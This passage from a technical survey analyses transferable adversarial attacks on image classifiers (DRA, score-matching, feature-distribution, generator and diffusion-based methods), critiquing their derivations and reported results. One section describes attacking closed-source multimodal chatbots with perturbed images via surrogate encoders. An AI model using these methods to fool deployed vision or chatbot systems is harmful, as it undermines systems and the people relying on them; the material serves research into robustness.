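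Smoothness could also explain part of the improvement. Replacing ReLU with SoftPlus makes the surrogate smoother, whether or not its gradient points toward lower density. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability with Adversarial Weight Tuning* (2025) cites a 2021 theoretical result by Yang and others, in which a lower bound on transfer depends on how smooth the models are and how similar their gradients are.

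### Distribution-Relevant Attack

Zhu and colleagues retrain the surrogate's weights in their Distribution-Relevant Attack (DRA). Let $g_y(x) = \nabla_x \log p_\theta(y|x)$ be the classifier gradient of a surrogate with weights θ. DRA aims to shrink the average squared distance between this gradient and the score, over classes y and images x of class y. Expanding the square gives three terms:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|g_y - s_y\|^2 = \mathbb{E}\,\|g_y\|^2 \;-\; 2\,\mathbb{E}[\,g_y \cdot s_y\,] \;+\; \mathbb{E}\,\|s_y\|^2$$

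The last term depends only on the data, so training can ignore it. Integration by parts deals with the middle term. The components of $g_y$ are the first derivatives of $\log p_\theta(y|x)$, so the derivatives $\partial g_i/\partial x_i$ are its second derivatives, one for each pixel value. They form the diagonal of the Hessian, the table of all second derivatives, and the sum of a diagonal is the trace. Since the middle term has a factor of −2 and integration by parts contributes another minus sign, the matching loss becomes

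$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{match}} = \mathbb{E}\,\|g_y\|^2 + 2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{tr}\,\nabla_x^2 \log p_\theta(y|x)\big].$$

For the arrow g(x) = a(0.1 − x) in the Gaussian check, the squared length averages 0.01a² and the trace is −a, so the loss is 0.01a² − 2a. The loss is smallest at a = 100, where g equals the true score. Its value there is −100 because the loss is the squared distance minus a constant, which is 100 here. At a = 50 the loss is −75, so the squared distance is 25.

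The derivation assumes that the density is differentiable and falls to zero far from the data. Photographs fit the differentiability assumption poorly because pixel values are limited to the range 0 to 1, and many pixels in overexposed skies and black backgrounds are exactly at a limit, where the density stops abruptly. Song and Ermon had to add noise to CIFAR-10 images before their score-matching loss settled. Zhu and colleagues describe randomly cropping the training images but not adding noise.

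The trace also poses a practical problem. Computing it exactly takes a number of backpropagations proportional to the number of pixel values, which is 150,528 for a single image. Zhu and colleagues use Hutchinson's estimator, which replaces the trace with an average over random vectors v whose components are uncorrelated and have mean square 1:

$$\mathrm{tr}\,H = \mathbb{E}_v\big[v^{\mathsf T} H v\big]$$

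A two-by-two matrix H shows why this works. Let its diagonal entries be a and d and both off-diagonal entries be b, and let each component of v be +1 or −1 with equal probability. Then $v^{\mathsf T}Hv$ is a + d + 2b when the signs agree and a + d − 2b when they differ, so the average is a + d, the trace. A single draw can be far off, but the errors tend to cancel over many images and training steps. Zhu and colleagues draw one random vector per image.

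The estimate can be computed without building the full Hessian. The program backpropagates once to get $g_y$, takes its dot product with v, and backpropagates through the result to get Hv. A final dot product with v gives the estimate. The number of backpropagations doesn't depend on the size of the image.

The full method then runs as follows.

1. Start from a classifier already trained on ImageNet, such as PyTorch's ResNet-50.
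2. Continue training it on the same images with the cross-entropy loss plus λ times the matching loss. Zhu and colleagues set λ = 6 and train for 20 epochs, or passes through the data, in batches of 32. The learning rate is 0.001 and drops to a tenth of that at epoch 10.
3. Run ordinary PGD, untargeted or targeted, on the resulting network.

The λ in this method is a weight in the training loss, unrelated to the factor λ in the Intrinsic Adversarial Attack. Training a ResNet-50 surrogate takes about 160 hours on a Tesla V100 graphics processor, at 8 hours per epoch. The attacker trains each surrogate only once and can use it for all 1,000 target classes. Many targeted attacks based on generators, networks that produce the perturbation directly, need a separately trained generator for each class. In Wang and colleagues' benchmark, DRA's average transfer rate is 86.4%, compared with 48.1% for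 the Intrinsic Adversarial Attack.

### Score Matching-Based Attack

*Probability-Distribution-Guided Adversarial Sample Attacks for Boosting Transferability and Interpretability* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2023) proposes the Score Matching-Based Attack. The paper was published in *Mathematics* in July 2023, two months after a preprint titled *Probability Distribution-Guided Adversarial Sample Attacks*. DRA trains the classifier gradient to match the whole score, whereas this attack computes the two terms of the Bayes identity, the classifier gradient and the gradient of log p(x), separately from the same network. To obtain the gradient of log p(x), it treats the classifier as a joint energy-based model, an idea the preprint takes from Grathwohl and others (2019).

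An energy-based model gives every input a number and defines the input's probability as the exponential of that number, divided by whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. In the joint version, the numbers are the classifier's logits, and they define a density over images and labels together:

$$p_\theta(x, y) = \frac{\exp f_y(x)}{Z}, \qquad p_\theta(x) = \sum_k p_\theta(x, k) = \frac{\sum_k \exp f_k(x)}{Z}$$

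Dividing the first expression by the second gives the softmax, so the classifier's label probabilities are the same as before. The new element is $p_\theta(x)$, a density for the image without its label. The unknown constant Z again drops out of the gradient:

$$\nabla_x \log p_\theta(x) = \sum_k p_\theta(k|x)\,\nabla_x f_k(x)$$

This is the average that the softmax subtracts from $\nabla_x f_y(x)$ in the classifier gradient. Adding it back leaves $\nabla_x f_y(x)$, the gradient of a single logit, as the estimate of the class score.

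In an ordinary classifier, nothing forces this estimate to be right, because, as Srinivas and Fleuret showed, the cross-entropy loss ignores any function added to all the logits. Li and colleagues' extra training addresses exactly this freedom, because it fits the gradient of $\log p_\theta(x)$ to the images themselves. Their loss is the cross-entropy plus λ times

$$\mathbb{E}_{p(x)}\,\mathbb{E}_v\Big[\, v^{\mathsf T}\,\nabla_x^2 \log p_\theta(x)\; v + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\big\|\nabla_x \log p_\theta(x)\big\|^2 \Big].$$

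This loss is half of the corresponding squared-distance loss, averaged over images of all classes together. It again uses a random vector in place of the exact trace, which makes it sliced score matching. The preprint uses ResNet-18 as the surrogate, λ = 5 and batches of 16 ImageNet images.

The preprint gives two conflicting formulas for the final attack. One follows the gradient of $\log p_\theta(t|x)$, which is ordinary PGD, and the other follows the sum of both Bayes terms. The choice makes a large difference. Suppose training succeeded completely in the Gaussian example, so the logits were the two log densities. The gradient of B's logit would be the score of B and lead toward B's mean, but the gradient of log p(B|x) would still point along (4, 20), on the straight line that leads away from the data. If the attack follows only log p(t|x), the newly learned density affects it only indirectly,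 through weights that both terms share.

The preprint compares the Score Matching-Based Attack with five others, including PGD and the Skip Gradient Method, on 10,000 ImageNet validation images that the surrogate classifies correctly. The perturbation budget is 16/255. The victim models are four convolutional networks, a vision transformer and three versions of DenseNet-121 trained to resist attacks or image corruption. The Score Matching-Based Attack has the highest success rate of the six in both untargeted and targeted attacks. Untargeted PGD succeeds 45.05% of the time against the ordinary model it fools most often, but only 3.25% of the time against the vision transformer.

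DRA, published the year before, was not among the five. The preprint also lists 10 steps, with no separate number for targeted attacks. Zhu and colleagues use 300 steps for targeted attacks, so the targeted comparison may understate how well PGD can perform.

Success rates were lower on CIFAR-100, which has small images and only 500 training images per class. The preprint attributes this to the difficulty of estimating a distribution from few small images, and reports that training on more or larger ImageNet images raised the success rate. This increase would be expected if the attack depends on the estimated density, but also if more training simply produced a better surrogate.

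### Images of one class with the label of another

DRA's matching loss averages over images paired with their own class labels, so training compares the gradient for "corn" with the score of the corn class only on photographs of corn. A targeted attack that turns a tree frog into corn uses the gradient for "corn" on a photograph of a tree frog, and the matching loss includes no such pairs.

With only two classes, the match on the frog's side even works against the attack. Because the two probabilities add up to 1, their gradients are tied together:

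$$\nabla_x \log p_\theta(B|x) = -\,\frac{p_\theta(A|x)}{p_\theta(B|x)}\;\nabla_x \log p_\theta(A|x)$$

If training succeeds on images of A, the gradient on the right is the score of A. The targeted attack toward B then moves directly away from A's distribution, regardless of where B is. In the Gaussian example, at the point (−2, −0.11) just below A's mean, the score of A is (0, 1) and the score of B is (4, 21). A targeted attack on the matched surrogate would follow (0, −1), making no progress in the first coordinate and moving the wrong way in the second.

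With 1,000 classes the constraint is looser. The classifier gradients of all classes, weighted by their probabilities, add up to zero at every image. A match for "tree frog" on a photograph of a tree frog therefore fixes the weighted sum of the other 999 gradients, but does not fix the gradient for "corn". That gradient can still be useful if what the network learned from photographs of corn carries over to other images. Zhu and colleagues' pictures suggest that some of it does, since targeted perturbations that start from a plain grey image show recognisable features of the target class. The derivation does not guarantee this, because it depends on how the network generalises.

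An untargeted attack fits the training better, at least at first, because it uses the gradient for the true label on an image of that class, the case that the matching loss covers. Later steps use the same gradient on an image the attack has already altered, and the training data contains no photographs quite like it.

The Score Matching-Based Attack avoids part of this difficulty. A targeted attack needs two terms. The first, $\log p_\theta(x)$, is fitted to images of every class, including tree frogs, so it has been trained on images like the one the attack starts from. The second comes from cross-entropy training, which fits the label probabilities on those images but not the gradients of those probabilities.

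### What a correct classifier's gradient can match

The Bayes identity limits how well a surrogate can meet both of DRA's training goals at once. Cross-entropy is lowest when the surrogate's probabilities equal the true p(y|x), but the gradient of such a surrogate matches the score only where $\nabla_x \log p(x)$ is zero. In the Gaussian example, the average squared distance between the gradient and the score is about 97 for the best possible classifier, compared with 101 for a model whose gradient is zero everywhere and which would be useless for any attack.

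DRA also could not give up on correct probabilities and match the score exactly. An exact match everywhere would make $\log p_\theta(y|x)$ equal to $\log p(x|y)$ plus a constant. A probability cannot exceed 1, so $\log p_\theta(y|x)$ cannot exceed zero, even at the peak of the density. At an average image, it would therefore be at least as far below zero as the log density is below its peak. For Gaussian samples, this makes the cross-entropy loss at least as large as the gap found earlier, which is 1 in the two-dimensional example and 75,264 for a full-sized image. Uniform guessing gives a loss of only 0.69 with two classes and 6.9 with 1,000. Photographs are not Gaussian, but any surrogate that still classifies them well must stay far from an exact match.

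Zhu and colleagues claim only that the retrained gradient aligns with the score better than the original one did. A modest improvement may be enough for their attack, because PGD uses only the sign of each gradient component. A surrogate whose gradient had the direction of the score and a hundredth of its length would produce the same steps, even though the squared distance between the two would still be about 98% of the score's squared length. The increase in cross-entropy would also be a hundredth as large as with a full-length match. The results still show some conflict between matching the score and classifying images, since retraining lowered the ResNet-50's test accuracy from 76.13% to 61.06%.

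The Score Matching-Based Attack has no such conflict in principle. If each logit equals the logarithm of p(k)p(x|k), the softmax gives the true label probabilities and summing p(k)p(x|k) over classes gives the true density of images, so the same network minimises both parts of the loss.

### Networks with ReLU

Integration by parts needs a gradient that varies smoothly, so the appendix to Zhu and colleagues' paper assumes that the functions involved are differentiable. ResNet-50 does not meet this condition. Its ReLUs divide pixel space into a huge number of small regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the pixels. The logit gradients are therefore constant inside a region and jump at its edges. Hardly any training image lies exactly on an edge, so a program that computes the logits' second derivatives returns zero.

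Jumps in the gradient matter, as an example with one pixel shows. Suppose the data are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, so the score is −x. Suppose also that the model's gradient is −a for positive x and +a for negative x, so it jumps at zero. The true mean squared distance between the gradient and the score is about a² − 1.6a + 1, which is smallest near a = 0.8. But the computed second derivative is zero at every image, so the matching loss reduces to a², which is smallest at a = 0. Training on this loss would therefore remove the gradient even though it points in the right direction.

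In a classifier some curvature remains, because the softmax is smooth even when the logits are not. Zhu and colleagues do not calculate what becomes of their loss in this case. The following calculation is not from their paper, but it takes only a few lines. Take two classes, let p be the probability of the correct label, and let D be the gradient of the correct logit minus the gradient of the other one. Inside a linear region D is constant, and

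$$g_y = (1-p)\,D, \qquad \mathrm{tr}\,\nabla_x^2 \log p_\theta(y|x) = -\,p(1-p)\,\|D\|^2.$$

Putting both into the matching loss gives, for each image,

$$(1-p)^2\|D\|^2 - 2p(1-p)\|D\|^2 = (1-p)(1-3p)\,\|D\|^2.$$

The factor in front of ‖D‖² is positive for p below 1/3 and negative above it. It reaches its lowest value, −1/3, at p = 2/3 and returns to zero as p approaches 1. An accurate classifier gives most training images a probability well above 1/3, so for those images the computed loss falls as the two logit gradients differ more.

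The three-pixel classifier used earlier to illustrate FGSM has p = 0.599 and ‖D‖² = 29, so its matching loss at that image is −9.3. Doubling all the weights and adjusting the constants to keep the probabilities the same lowers the loss to −37.1, and further doubling would lower it without limit. The true loss, averaged over the data, cannot fall without limit because a squared distance is never negative. However, a flexible network can have steep slopes at every training image and bend back between them, and the computed loss leaves out those bends.

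With more than two classes, the formula gains another negative term, proportional to how much the gradients of the wrong logits differ from one another. This term favors spreading those gradients apart, even for images with p below 1/3. A targeted attack depends on these gradients, but the term contains no information about where images of the target class lie.

Two details, batch normalisation and the activation function, determine how far the calculation applies to the networks that Zhu and colleagues trained. ResNet-50 contains batch normalisation, which rescales the values in each layer by their mean and spread. With the mean and spread held fixed, this is a linear operation and the formula is exact. If the network recomputes them from each batch during training, the logits acquire some curvature. The paper does not mention replacing the ReLU activation, but a smooth substitute such as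 SoftPlus in the training code would restore the missing part of the trace. The slope of SoftPlus also rises from 0 to 1, but over a band about 1/β wide, so images that fall inside the band contribute the curvature that is missed with ReLU. With a large β the band is narrow and few images fall in it, which makes the estimate noisy.

The same calculation gives the opposite result for the Score Matching-Based Attack. Inside a linear region, the trace for $\log p_\theta(x)$ is the variance of the logit gradients across classes, and the other part of the loss is half a squared length. Neither can be negative, so the computed loss cannot fall below zero, although the true loss should be negative at its minimum. For the three-pixel classifier, the computed loss is 7.1, and doubling the weights raises it to 28.3. Training on this loss would shrink the logit gradients, whereas DRA's loss would enlarge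 the differences between them. If both teams trained ordinary ReLU networks with fixed normalisation, their added losses had opposite effects. Yet both report much better transfer than PGD, and a closer match to the score can hardly explain both results.

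## Matching the target class in a network's feature space

Several attacks change an image's pixels until its features in the surrogate resemble those of the target class, without estimating a density over pixels. The features $f_l(x)$ are the numbers that layer $l$ of the surrogate outputs for image $x$. Some of these attacks raise the estimated probability that $f_l(x)$ belongs to the target class. Others match the surrogate's outputs on many images of that class, move toward a region where the class is dense, or copy the features of a single target image.

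Two images can have nearly the same features and look nothing alike. *Transferable Perturbations of Deep Feature Distributions* (Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues, 2020) cites a 2016 result by Sabour and others, who brought the features of different images very close together while each image kept its appearance. The perturbation budget is also too small to bring the images close in pixels. ImageNet colour values have a standard deviation of about 57 levels. In units of that standard deviation, the straight-line distance between two unrelated photographs of 150,528 values is typically $\sqrt{2 \times 150{,}528}$, or 549. Changing every value by 16 levels moves an image by about 108. Even if every value moved toward one photograph, the distance to it would fall by only a fifth. An attack can therefore succeed completely in feature space and leave the image nearly as far in pixels from real images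 of the target class as it was before.

### Small classifiers on inner layers

In their Feature Distribution Attack (FDA), Inkawhich and colleagues train a small auxiliary network for each layer and class of interest, without changing the surrogate's weights. Each auxiliary network has two hidden layers of 200 units and estimates the probability that a set of features comes from its class. The attack then raises this probability for the target class, using 10 signed gradient steps with momentum and a perturbation budget of 16/255.

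FDA's auxiliary networks are classifiers and do not model how features are distributed, despite the attack's name. The probability they assign to the target class also rises when the features merely become less typical of the other classes, so FDA can move an image away from the data, as the classifier gradient did in the Gaussian example.

A variant, FDA+fd, also rewards distance from the original features:

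$$\max_\delta\; p\big(t\,|\,f_l(x+\delta)\big) + \eta\,\frac{\|f_l(x+\delta)-f_l(x)\|}{\|f_l(x)\|}$$

The added term does not depend on the target class. Inkawhich and colleagues set η to only one millionth, but the attack divides each step's gradient by its total size. Once the auxiliary network gives the target class a probability near one, its own gradient nearly vanishes, and the added term may determine the step's direction.

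In a test with all 1,000 ImageNet classes as possible targets, Inkawhich and colleagues used DenseNet-121 as the surrogate and ResNet-50 as the victim. Targeted PGD reached the target label in 0.6% of cases, iterative FGSM with momentum in 2.2%, and plain FDA in 18.1%. Adding the distance term raised FDA's rate to 30.9%, so a large part of the gain came from moving away from the original features. With the two networks swapped, the rates were 0.5%, 2.9%, 12.6% and 24.3%, in the same order. All the attacks took 10 steps, which is few for a targeted attack, so the PGD and FGSM baselines are weak.

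The effect of the distance term is clearer in the untargeted attacks. Lowering the estimated probability of the true class at an inner layer alone often did worse than iterative FGSM with momentum. Adding the distance term made the attack the strongest overall, though with one surrogate model, the distance term alone, which uses no class information, did slightly better.

How well FDA transfers depends heavily on which layer it attacks. Success peaked at a layer well inside each network and dropped when the attack used the logits instead, even with the same kind of auxiliary networks. The best layer for a given surrogate was the same for every victim. Attacks on early layers caused many errors but rarely made the victim predict the target class. They made the early features resemble those of the target class, but the resemblance faded in later layers, so matching features at one depth does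 not guarantee a match at another. Inkawhich and colleagues suggest that middle layers have already formed the concepts of the classes, while the last layers process them in ways specific to each network. In support, they found that the auxiliary networks' outputs begin to agree sharply with the surrogate's output just after the best layer.

*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) shows how much features vary between networks. The attacker optimised one perturbation for 20 images of the same class, using up to seven networks at once. Perturbations of the pixels could transfer to another network, but those added directly to a layer's features hardly transferred, apart from occasional successes at the first layer. FDA avoids this problem because it uses the features only to choose how to change the pixels, and every network receives the same pixels.

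### Several layers, and different training data

The surrogate may still give another label to an image whose features resemble the target class at a middle layer. Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues, in *Perturbing Across the Feature Hierarchy to Improve Standard and Strict Blackbox Attack Transferability* (2020), therefore extended FDA+fd to as many as five layers and added the cross-entropy loss for the target label. They also trained networks on different data sets. Two of these, A and B, each have 15 broad classes, such as "bird". The two sets have 10 classes in common but no images, and their birds come from different species.

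The table gives targeted success rates with ResNet-50 as the surrogate and DenseNet-121 as the victim.

| Attack | Both trained on all of ImageNet | Surrogate trained on A, victim on B | Surrogate trained on all of ImageNet, victim on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative FGSM with momentum | 3.0% | 11.7% | 3.3% |
| FDA, one layer | 19.4% | 45.8% | 21.0% |
| FDA, five layers | 38.6% | 61.9% | 45.5% |
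| FDA, one layer, plus cross-entropy | 40.3% | 50.1% | 17.2% |
| FDA, five layers, plus cross-entropy | 57.9% | 63.1% | 36.3% |

Cross-entropy helps most when both networks have the same 1,000 labels. It hurts when the surrogate has 1,000 labels and the victim has 15, presumably because the two networks' boundaries are then in different places. The extra layers help in all three settings. Inkawhich and colleagues chose the layers by trying combinations on this pair of architectures, but the gain also appears on VGG-16, which they did not use in the search. There, the full attack reaches 43.5% and iterative FGSM reaches 1.5%. In nearly every comparison, adding layers of one surrogate also worked better than adding more surrogates.

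The middle column is the best evidence that FDA captures something about the class itself. The victim was not trained on the surrogate's bird images, yet it often classified images as birds when they had been altered to have the surrogate's bird features. The success rate was higher, at 78.5%, when both networks were trained on B.

Inkawhich and colleagues also started from random noise and removed the limit on perturbation size. After 200 steps, DenseNet-121 assigned the target label to 65.8% of images made using features from four layers plus cross-entropy, against 10.1% for PGD. Without the limit, the attack could have produced a realistic image, but its objective had no term for realism, and DenseNet-121's label cannot show whether the result lies near real images.

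### A generator for each target class

Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2021), in *On Generating Transferable Targeted Perturbations*, argue that class boundaries differ too much between networks to guide a targeted attack, and propose matching distributions instead. Their method, TTP, trains a generator that alters any image in a single pass. A light blur smooths the generator's output, and clipping then keeps the change within the perturbation budget. Naseer and colleagues call the surrogate the discriminator, although its weights stay fixed. TTP uses it to compare the altered images with real images of the target class.

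The comparison uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one list of probabilities p is from another list q:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_j p_j \log\frac{p_j}{q_j}$$

Swapping p and q changes the value, so the loss adds the values for both orders. At each training step, the program draws random batches of source and target images and sends both through the surrogate. It turns the surrogate's outputs into probabilities with a softmax, pairs each altered image with the target image at the same position in the batch, and averages the loss over the pairs.

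For a surrogate trained on ImageNet labels, these outputs are the 1,000 logits. The "latent space" is the space of class probabilities, and the loss is closer to ordinary cross-entropy than the talk of distributions suggests. If the surrogate were certain of every target image, q would be 1 for the target class and 0 elsewhere, and KL(q‖p) would be exactly −log p(t|x), the cross-entropy for the target label. The loss differs because real target images also give a little probability to other classes. Suppose a photograph of a fire truck gets 0.90 for fire truck, 0.09 for tow truck and 0.01 for goose, and an altered image gets 0.90, 0.01 and 0.09. Cross-entropy for "fire truck" is 0.105 for both. The TTP loss relative to the photograph is 0.35 for the altered image and would be zero if the outputs matched, so training pushes the altered image's probabilities toward those that fire trucks usually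 get.

Because the pairing is random, this loss also does not reward matching whole distributions. Suppose half of all target images get a probability of 0.9 for the target class and the other half 0.6, with the rest going to one other class. A generator that reproduced this split exactly would have an average loss of 0.27, because half the time an altered image with one probability would be paired with a target image with the other. A generator that gave every altered image a probability of 0.78 would have an average loss of 0.13. In general, the loss is lowest when all altered images produce the same central output.

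Naseer and colleagues add two further terms to this loss. The first applies the same KL loss to source images that have been rotated, cropped, flipped or recoloured and then passed through the generator. The generator then has to add patterns of the target class that survive such changes. The second, a neighbourhood term, compares relations within a batch. It computes the cosine similarity between each altered image and each altered augmented copy, and separately between each pair of target images, and turns every row of similarities into probabilities. Another two-way KL divergence penalises differences between the two resulting tables. If the outputs for all altered images were identical, their table would not match that of the fire trucks, which differ from one another, so this term restores some of the spread that the pairwise loss removes.

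Training a generator uses 50,000 source images and 1,300 images of the target class, and runs for 20 epochs. The generator attacks only that class, so a test with 100 targets required 100 generators.

Naseer and colleagues altered 49,950 validation images for each of ten target classes, using ResNet-50 as the surrogate and a budget of 16/255. TTP reached the target label 81.64% of the time on DenseNet-121 and 78.15% on VGG-19. CDA, an earlier attack that uses the same generator architecture with a variant of cross-entropy, reached 73.57% and 64.58%, and PGD reached only 1.38% and 0.92%. Most of TTP's gain over PGD therefore comes from using a generator. TTP did much worse with VGG-19 as the surrogate, reaching 45.77% on DenseNet-121. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Transferable Targeted Adversarial Examples*, later reported 95.13% from VGG-19 to DenseNet-121 with a method that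 learns "transferable distribution information", though the two figures come from separate experiments.

An ablation adds the parts of TTP one at a time to separate the effect of the loss from that of the other parts. On a VGG-16 trained on stylised images, the pairwise KL loss alone gave more than twice the transfer of CDA or of a generator trained with plain cross-entropy. Augmentation increased transfer by another large amount, and the neighbourhood term increased it further. The KL loss evidently provides a benefit that cross-entropy does not, but augmentation helps transfer in general, and its effect can be explained without a theory of distributions.

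Results with a surrogate trained without labels better support Naseer and colleagues' claim that TTP needs no class boundaries. Using features from MoCo, which learns by recognising different views of the same photograph, TTP transferred better than both earlier generators did with a surrogate trained on labels. Using paintings instead of photographs as source images made little difference.

The attack mostly failed on networks trained to resist small perturbations, succeeding 4.63% and 0.56% of the time against two such versions of ResNet-50. These networks also recognise fire trucks, so they should have classified the image as one if the attack had really moved it into the distribution of fire truck photographs.

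*Improving Sustainability of Adversarial Examples in Class-Incremental Learning* (2025) says generative attacks are growing more popular because they transfer better. It lists CGNC (2024), GAKer (2024) and AIM (2025) among TTP's successors. Zhu and colleagues also compared DRA with TTP.

### Dense regions and easy samples

Gao, Qi and colleagues, in *Perturbation Towards Easy Samples Improves Targeted Adversarial Transferability* (2023), build on Zhu, Sun and Li's finding that moving images toward low-density regions helps untargeted attacks. They trained networks on 200 points from two overlapping Gaussian classes and saw small pits in the decision regions, where the boundary had bent to fit an outlier. Networks trained on the same points can form the same pits, which would explain why images moved into them transfer. But a low-density region need not belong to the target class, so a pit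 is a poor destination for a targeted attack. Gao and colleagues propose moving images toward the places where training images of the target class are densest.

The paper defines local density as the number of training images of a class within distance r of an image, divided by the volume of that ball. If two networks nearly agree, on average, on the n training images inside the ball, the paper's main theorem bounds their average difference on new images of the class in the same ball. The bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, apart from a logarithmic factor, because more training images constrain both networks more.

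The theorem supports the attack less than it seems to. It covers images drawn from the target class, and an altered tree frog is not a draw from the distribution of corn. The bound is also far too loose for images. With d pixel values, one of its terms contains the factor

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\cdot\frac{(\pi d/4)^{d/2}}{\Gamma(d/2+1)}},$$

where Γ extends the factorial to fractions. (This form follows from writing the density in the theorem as n divided by the ball's volume.) The second fraction is 1.57 for two dimensions but roughly doubles with each one added. For the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, the bound exceeds $10^{400}$, although two probabilities can never differ by more than 1. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that agreement weakens as the dimension grows, and expect dense regions to keep their advantage over sparse ones. In their two-dimensional example, three networks did agree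 more where the points were denser.

Photographs are nearly all far apart, so counting neighbours is not a workable way to find where a class is dense. Gao and colleagues instead look for easy samples, meaning images on which the network has low loss. Under assumptions about the smoothness of the loss, they prove that training reduces the loss faster where a class is dense. If training stops before the network has fitted every image, the images with low loss should therefore tend to come from dense regions. The method picks target-class images whose loss and gradient length are both among the smallest, and averages the surrogate's outputs on them. The attack then changes an image until the surrogate's output on it is close to this average, called the anchor.

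An easy sample is an image that the surrogate confidently classifies correctly. Matching its output therefore means making the surrogate confident of the target class, which cross-entropy also does. Gao and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10 are consistent with this. Across three iterative attacks and six pairs of networks, matching an easy sample raised the success rate by 1 to 3 percentage points over matching a randomly chosen one, but by only 0.02 to 0.86 points over plain cross-entropy. Success rates were between 11% and 21%.

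The full method, the Easy Sample Matching Attack (ESMA), trains a generator to reach such anchors. One generator serves all ten target classes and takes up a twentieth of the storage of ten TTP generators. It receives the target class as an embedding, which is a list of numbers. Gao and colleagues first arrange the embeddings so that the distances between classes resemble those in the surrogate's outputs.

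Qi, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Deep Watermark Security*, extend ESMA and use it to test whether an attacker can erase or alter invisible watermarks in images. Their version, BEM-ESMA, mixes the surrogate's outputs on an altered image and an altered augmented copy before matching the anchor. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, they report these averages over seven ordinarily trained victims:

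| Attack | Targeted success |
|---|---|
| Iterative FGSM with momentum, 20 steps | 1.38% |
| Logit attack, 300 steps | 35.37% |
| TTP | 43.07% |
| ESMA | 51.76% |
| BEM-ESMA | 52.89% |

The Logit attack's only objective is to raise the target class's logit, and it usually applies random transformations to the image. It uses no generator or model of the target class, yet it succeeded 77.22% of the time on DenseNet-121, compared with 73.67% for TTP. TTP does better on victim networks less like the surrogate, such as Inception-v3, where it succeeded 33.49% of the time, compared with 17.62% for the Logit attack.

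ESMA's lead over TTP depends on the training data. Qi and colleagues trained every generator on 13,000 images from ten classes, while Naseer and colleagues used 50,000 from all of ImageNet. In Naseer and colleagues' similar test, which shared nine of the ten classes, TTP's success rates were 84.42% on DenseNet-121 and 79.04% on VGG-19. In Qi and colleagues' test, ESMA's were 83.89% and 81.29%. ESMA seems to need less data and fewer generators for about the same success, but it is unclear how much of that comes from aiming at dense regions. When Qi and colleagues left out the prepared class embeddings, performance dropped substantially.

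They also checked whether ESMA raises the density of the target class around an image, the only direct measurement of this kind among the feature-space attacks. For each of 450 test images, they counted the real images of the target class within a radius of 600 before and after the attack, and scaled the counts so that the highest density was 1. Before the attack, 268 images had a density above 0.5. After an attack with a budget of 16/255, 283 did. This increase is in the predicted direction but tiny for an attack that fooled three of the victims more than 80% of the time. The radius is also very large. With colour values between 0 and 1, no two images of 150,528 values can be more than 388 apart, so the radius makes sense only on something like the scale used earlier, on which unrelated photographs are about 549 apart. A ball of radius 600 would then contain a large share of all photographs,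 and the count would be a poor measure of whether an image had come close to any of them.

*Let the Carrier Carry the Attack* (2026) makes a related argument about images generated with extra content, called the "carrier", that helps the attack. It assumes that an ideal classifier's preference for the target class does not fall as the carrier becomes more closely related to that class, and that real classifiers differ from the ideal one by a limited amount on average. More target-related content should then lead more victim classifiers to give the target label. The argument needs no theorem about density, but its assumption about the ideal classifier already contains most of the conclusion.

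### Aligning an image with a single target image

An attacker can also copy the features of one photograph instead of matching the whole class. The Activation Attack of 2019 did this at a single layer. In Naseer and colleagues' comparison, it made other ImageNet classifiers predict the target label at most 2% of the time. One photograph represents a class poorly because its features also reflect the background, lighting and angle.

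Copying a whole scene makes more sense when the victim model describes images in words. *Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Feature Optimal Alignment* (2025) attacks closed-source multimodal large language models, which are chatbots that accept pictures. The surrogates are image encoders such as CLIP, which learned to match pictures with captions. Such an encoder produces a list of features for each patch of an image. The attack groups the patch features of the altered image and the target image into clusters, then uses optimal transport to choose which target cluster each cluster in the altered image should resemble.

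Optimal transport gives each cluster equal weight and minimizes the total cost of moving one set of clusters onto the other. Suppose the altered image has clusters a and b, the target image has clusters 1 and 2, and the costs of moving are as follows.

| | To 1 | To 2 |
|---|---|---|
| From a | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| From b | 0.3 | 0.9 |

Transport requires every target cluster to receive its share. If each cluster instead went to its nearest counterpart, both a and b would go to 1, and nothing in the altered image would come to resemble 2. Sending a to 1 and b to 2 gives an average distance of 0.5, while sending a to 2 and b to 1 gives 0.25, so the second plan is best. The attack then changes the pixels to reduce the distance between the paired clusters. In practice, it finds a slightly blurred version of the best plan with the Sinkhorn algorithm, which alternately rescales the rows and columns of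 a table until both have the right totals. If the attack fails, it runs again with more clusters.

The 2025 paper describes matching two distributions, each made up of the patches within one image. The objective does not involve the density of a class. The altered image stays within the perturbation budget of the original, so its patches can resemble the target's in the encoder's feature space without resembling them in pixels.

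*Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) tries to explain why optimal transport should improve transfer. It compares the transport plan with uniform matching, which pulls every cluster toward every other with equal weight. In the example, uniform matching would give the high-cost pair b and 2 the same weight as any other. The paper proves that, under certain assumptions, one gradient step with the transport plan brings the victim's features closer to the target than one step with uniform matching. The proof covers only a single ordinary step from the same starting point, while the experimental gains the paper cites in support come from the complete attack.

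## Attacks that take the score from a diffusion model

Feature-space attacks do not use a density over pixels, and attacks that retrain a surrogate have to adapt a classifier to estimate one. A diffusion model estimates the score directly, because it generates images by following the score. Since 2023, several groups have built attacks that use pretrained diffusion models. Most of these attacks use the score to keep the image looking like its original class while the victim model's loss produces the error, rather than to pull the image toward the target class.

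### Learning the score from noised images

To train a diffusion model, a program takes a clean photograph $x_0$ and adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, which gives a noised image $x_\sigma$. For a known photograph, the gradient of the log density of its noised versions has a simple formula, $(x_0 - x_\sigma)/\sigma^2$. It points from the noised image back to the clean one. The network receives only $x_\sigma$ and σ, and training minimises the squared distance between its output and this arrow:

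$$\mathbb{E}\,\Big\|\, s_\theta(x_\sigma, \sigma) - \frac{x_0 - x_\sigma}{\sigma^2} \Big\|^2$$

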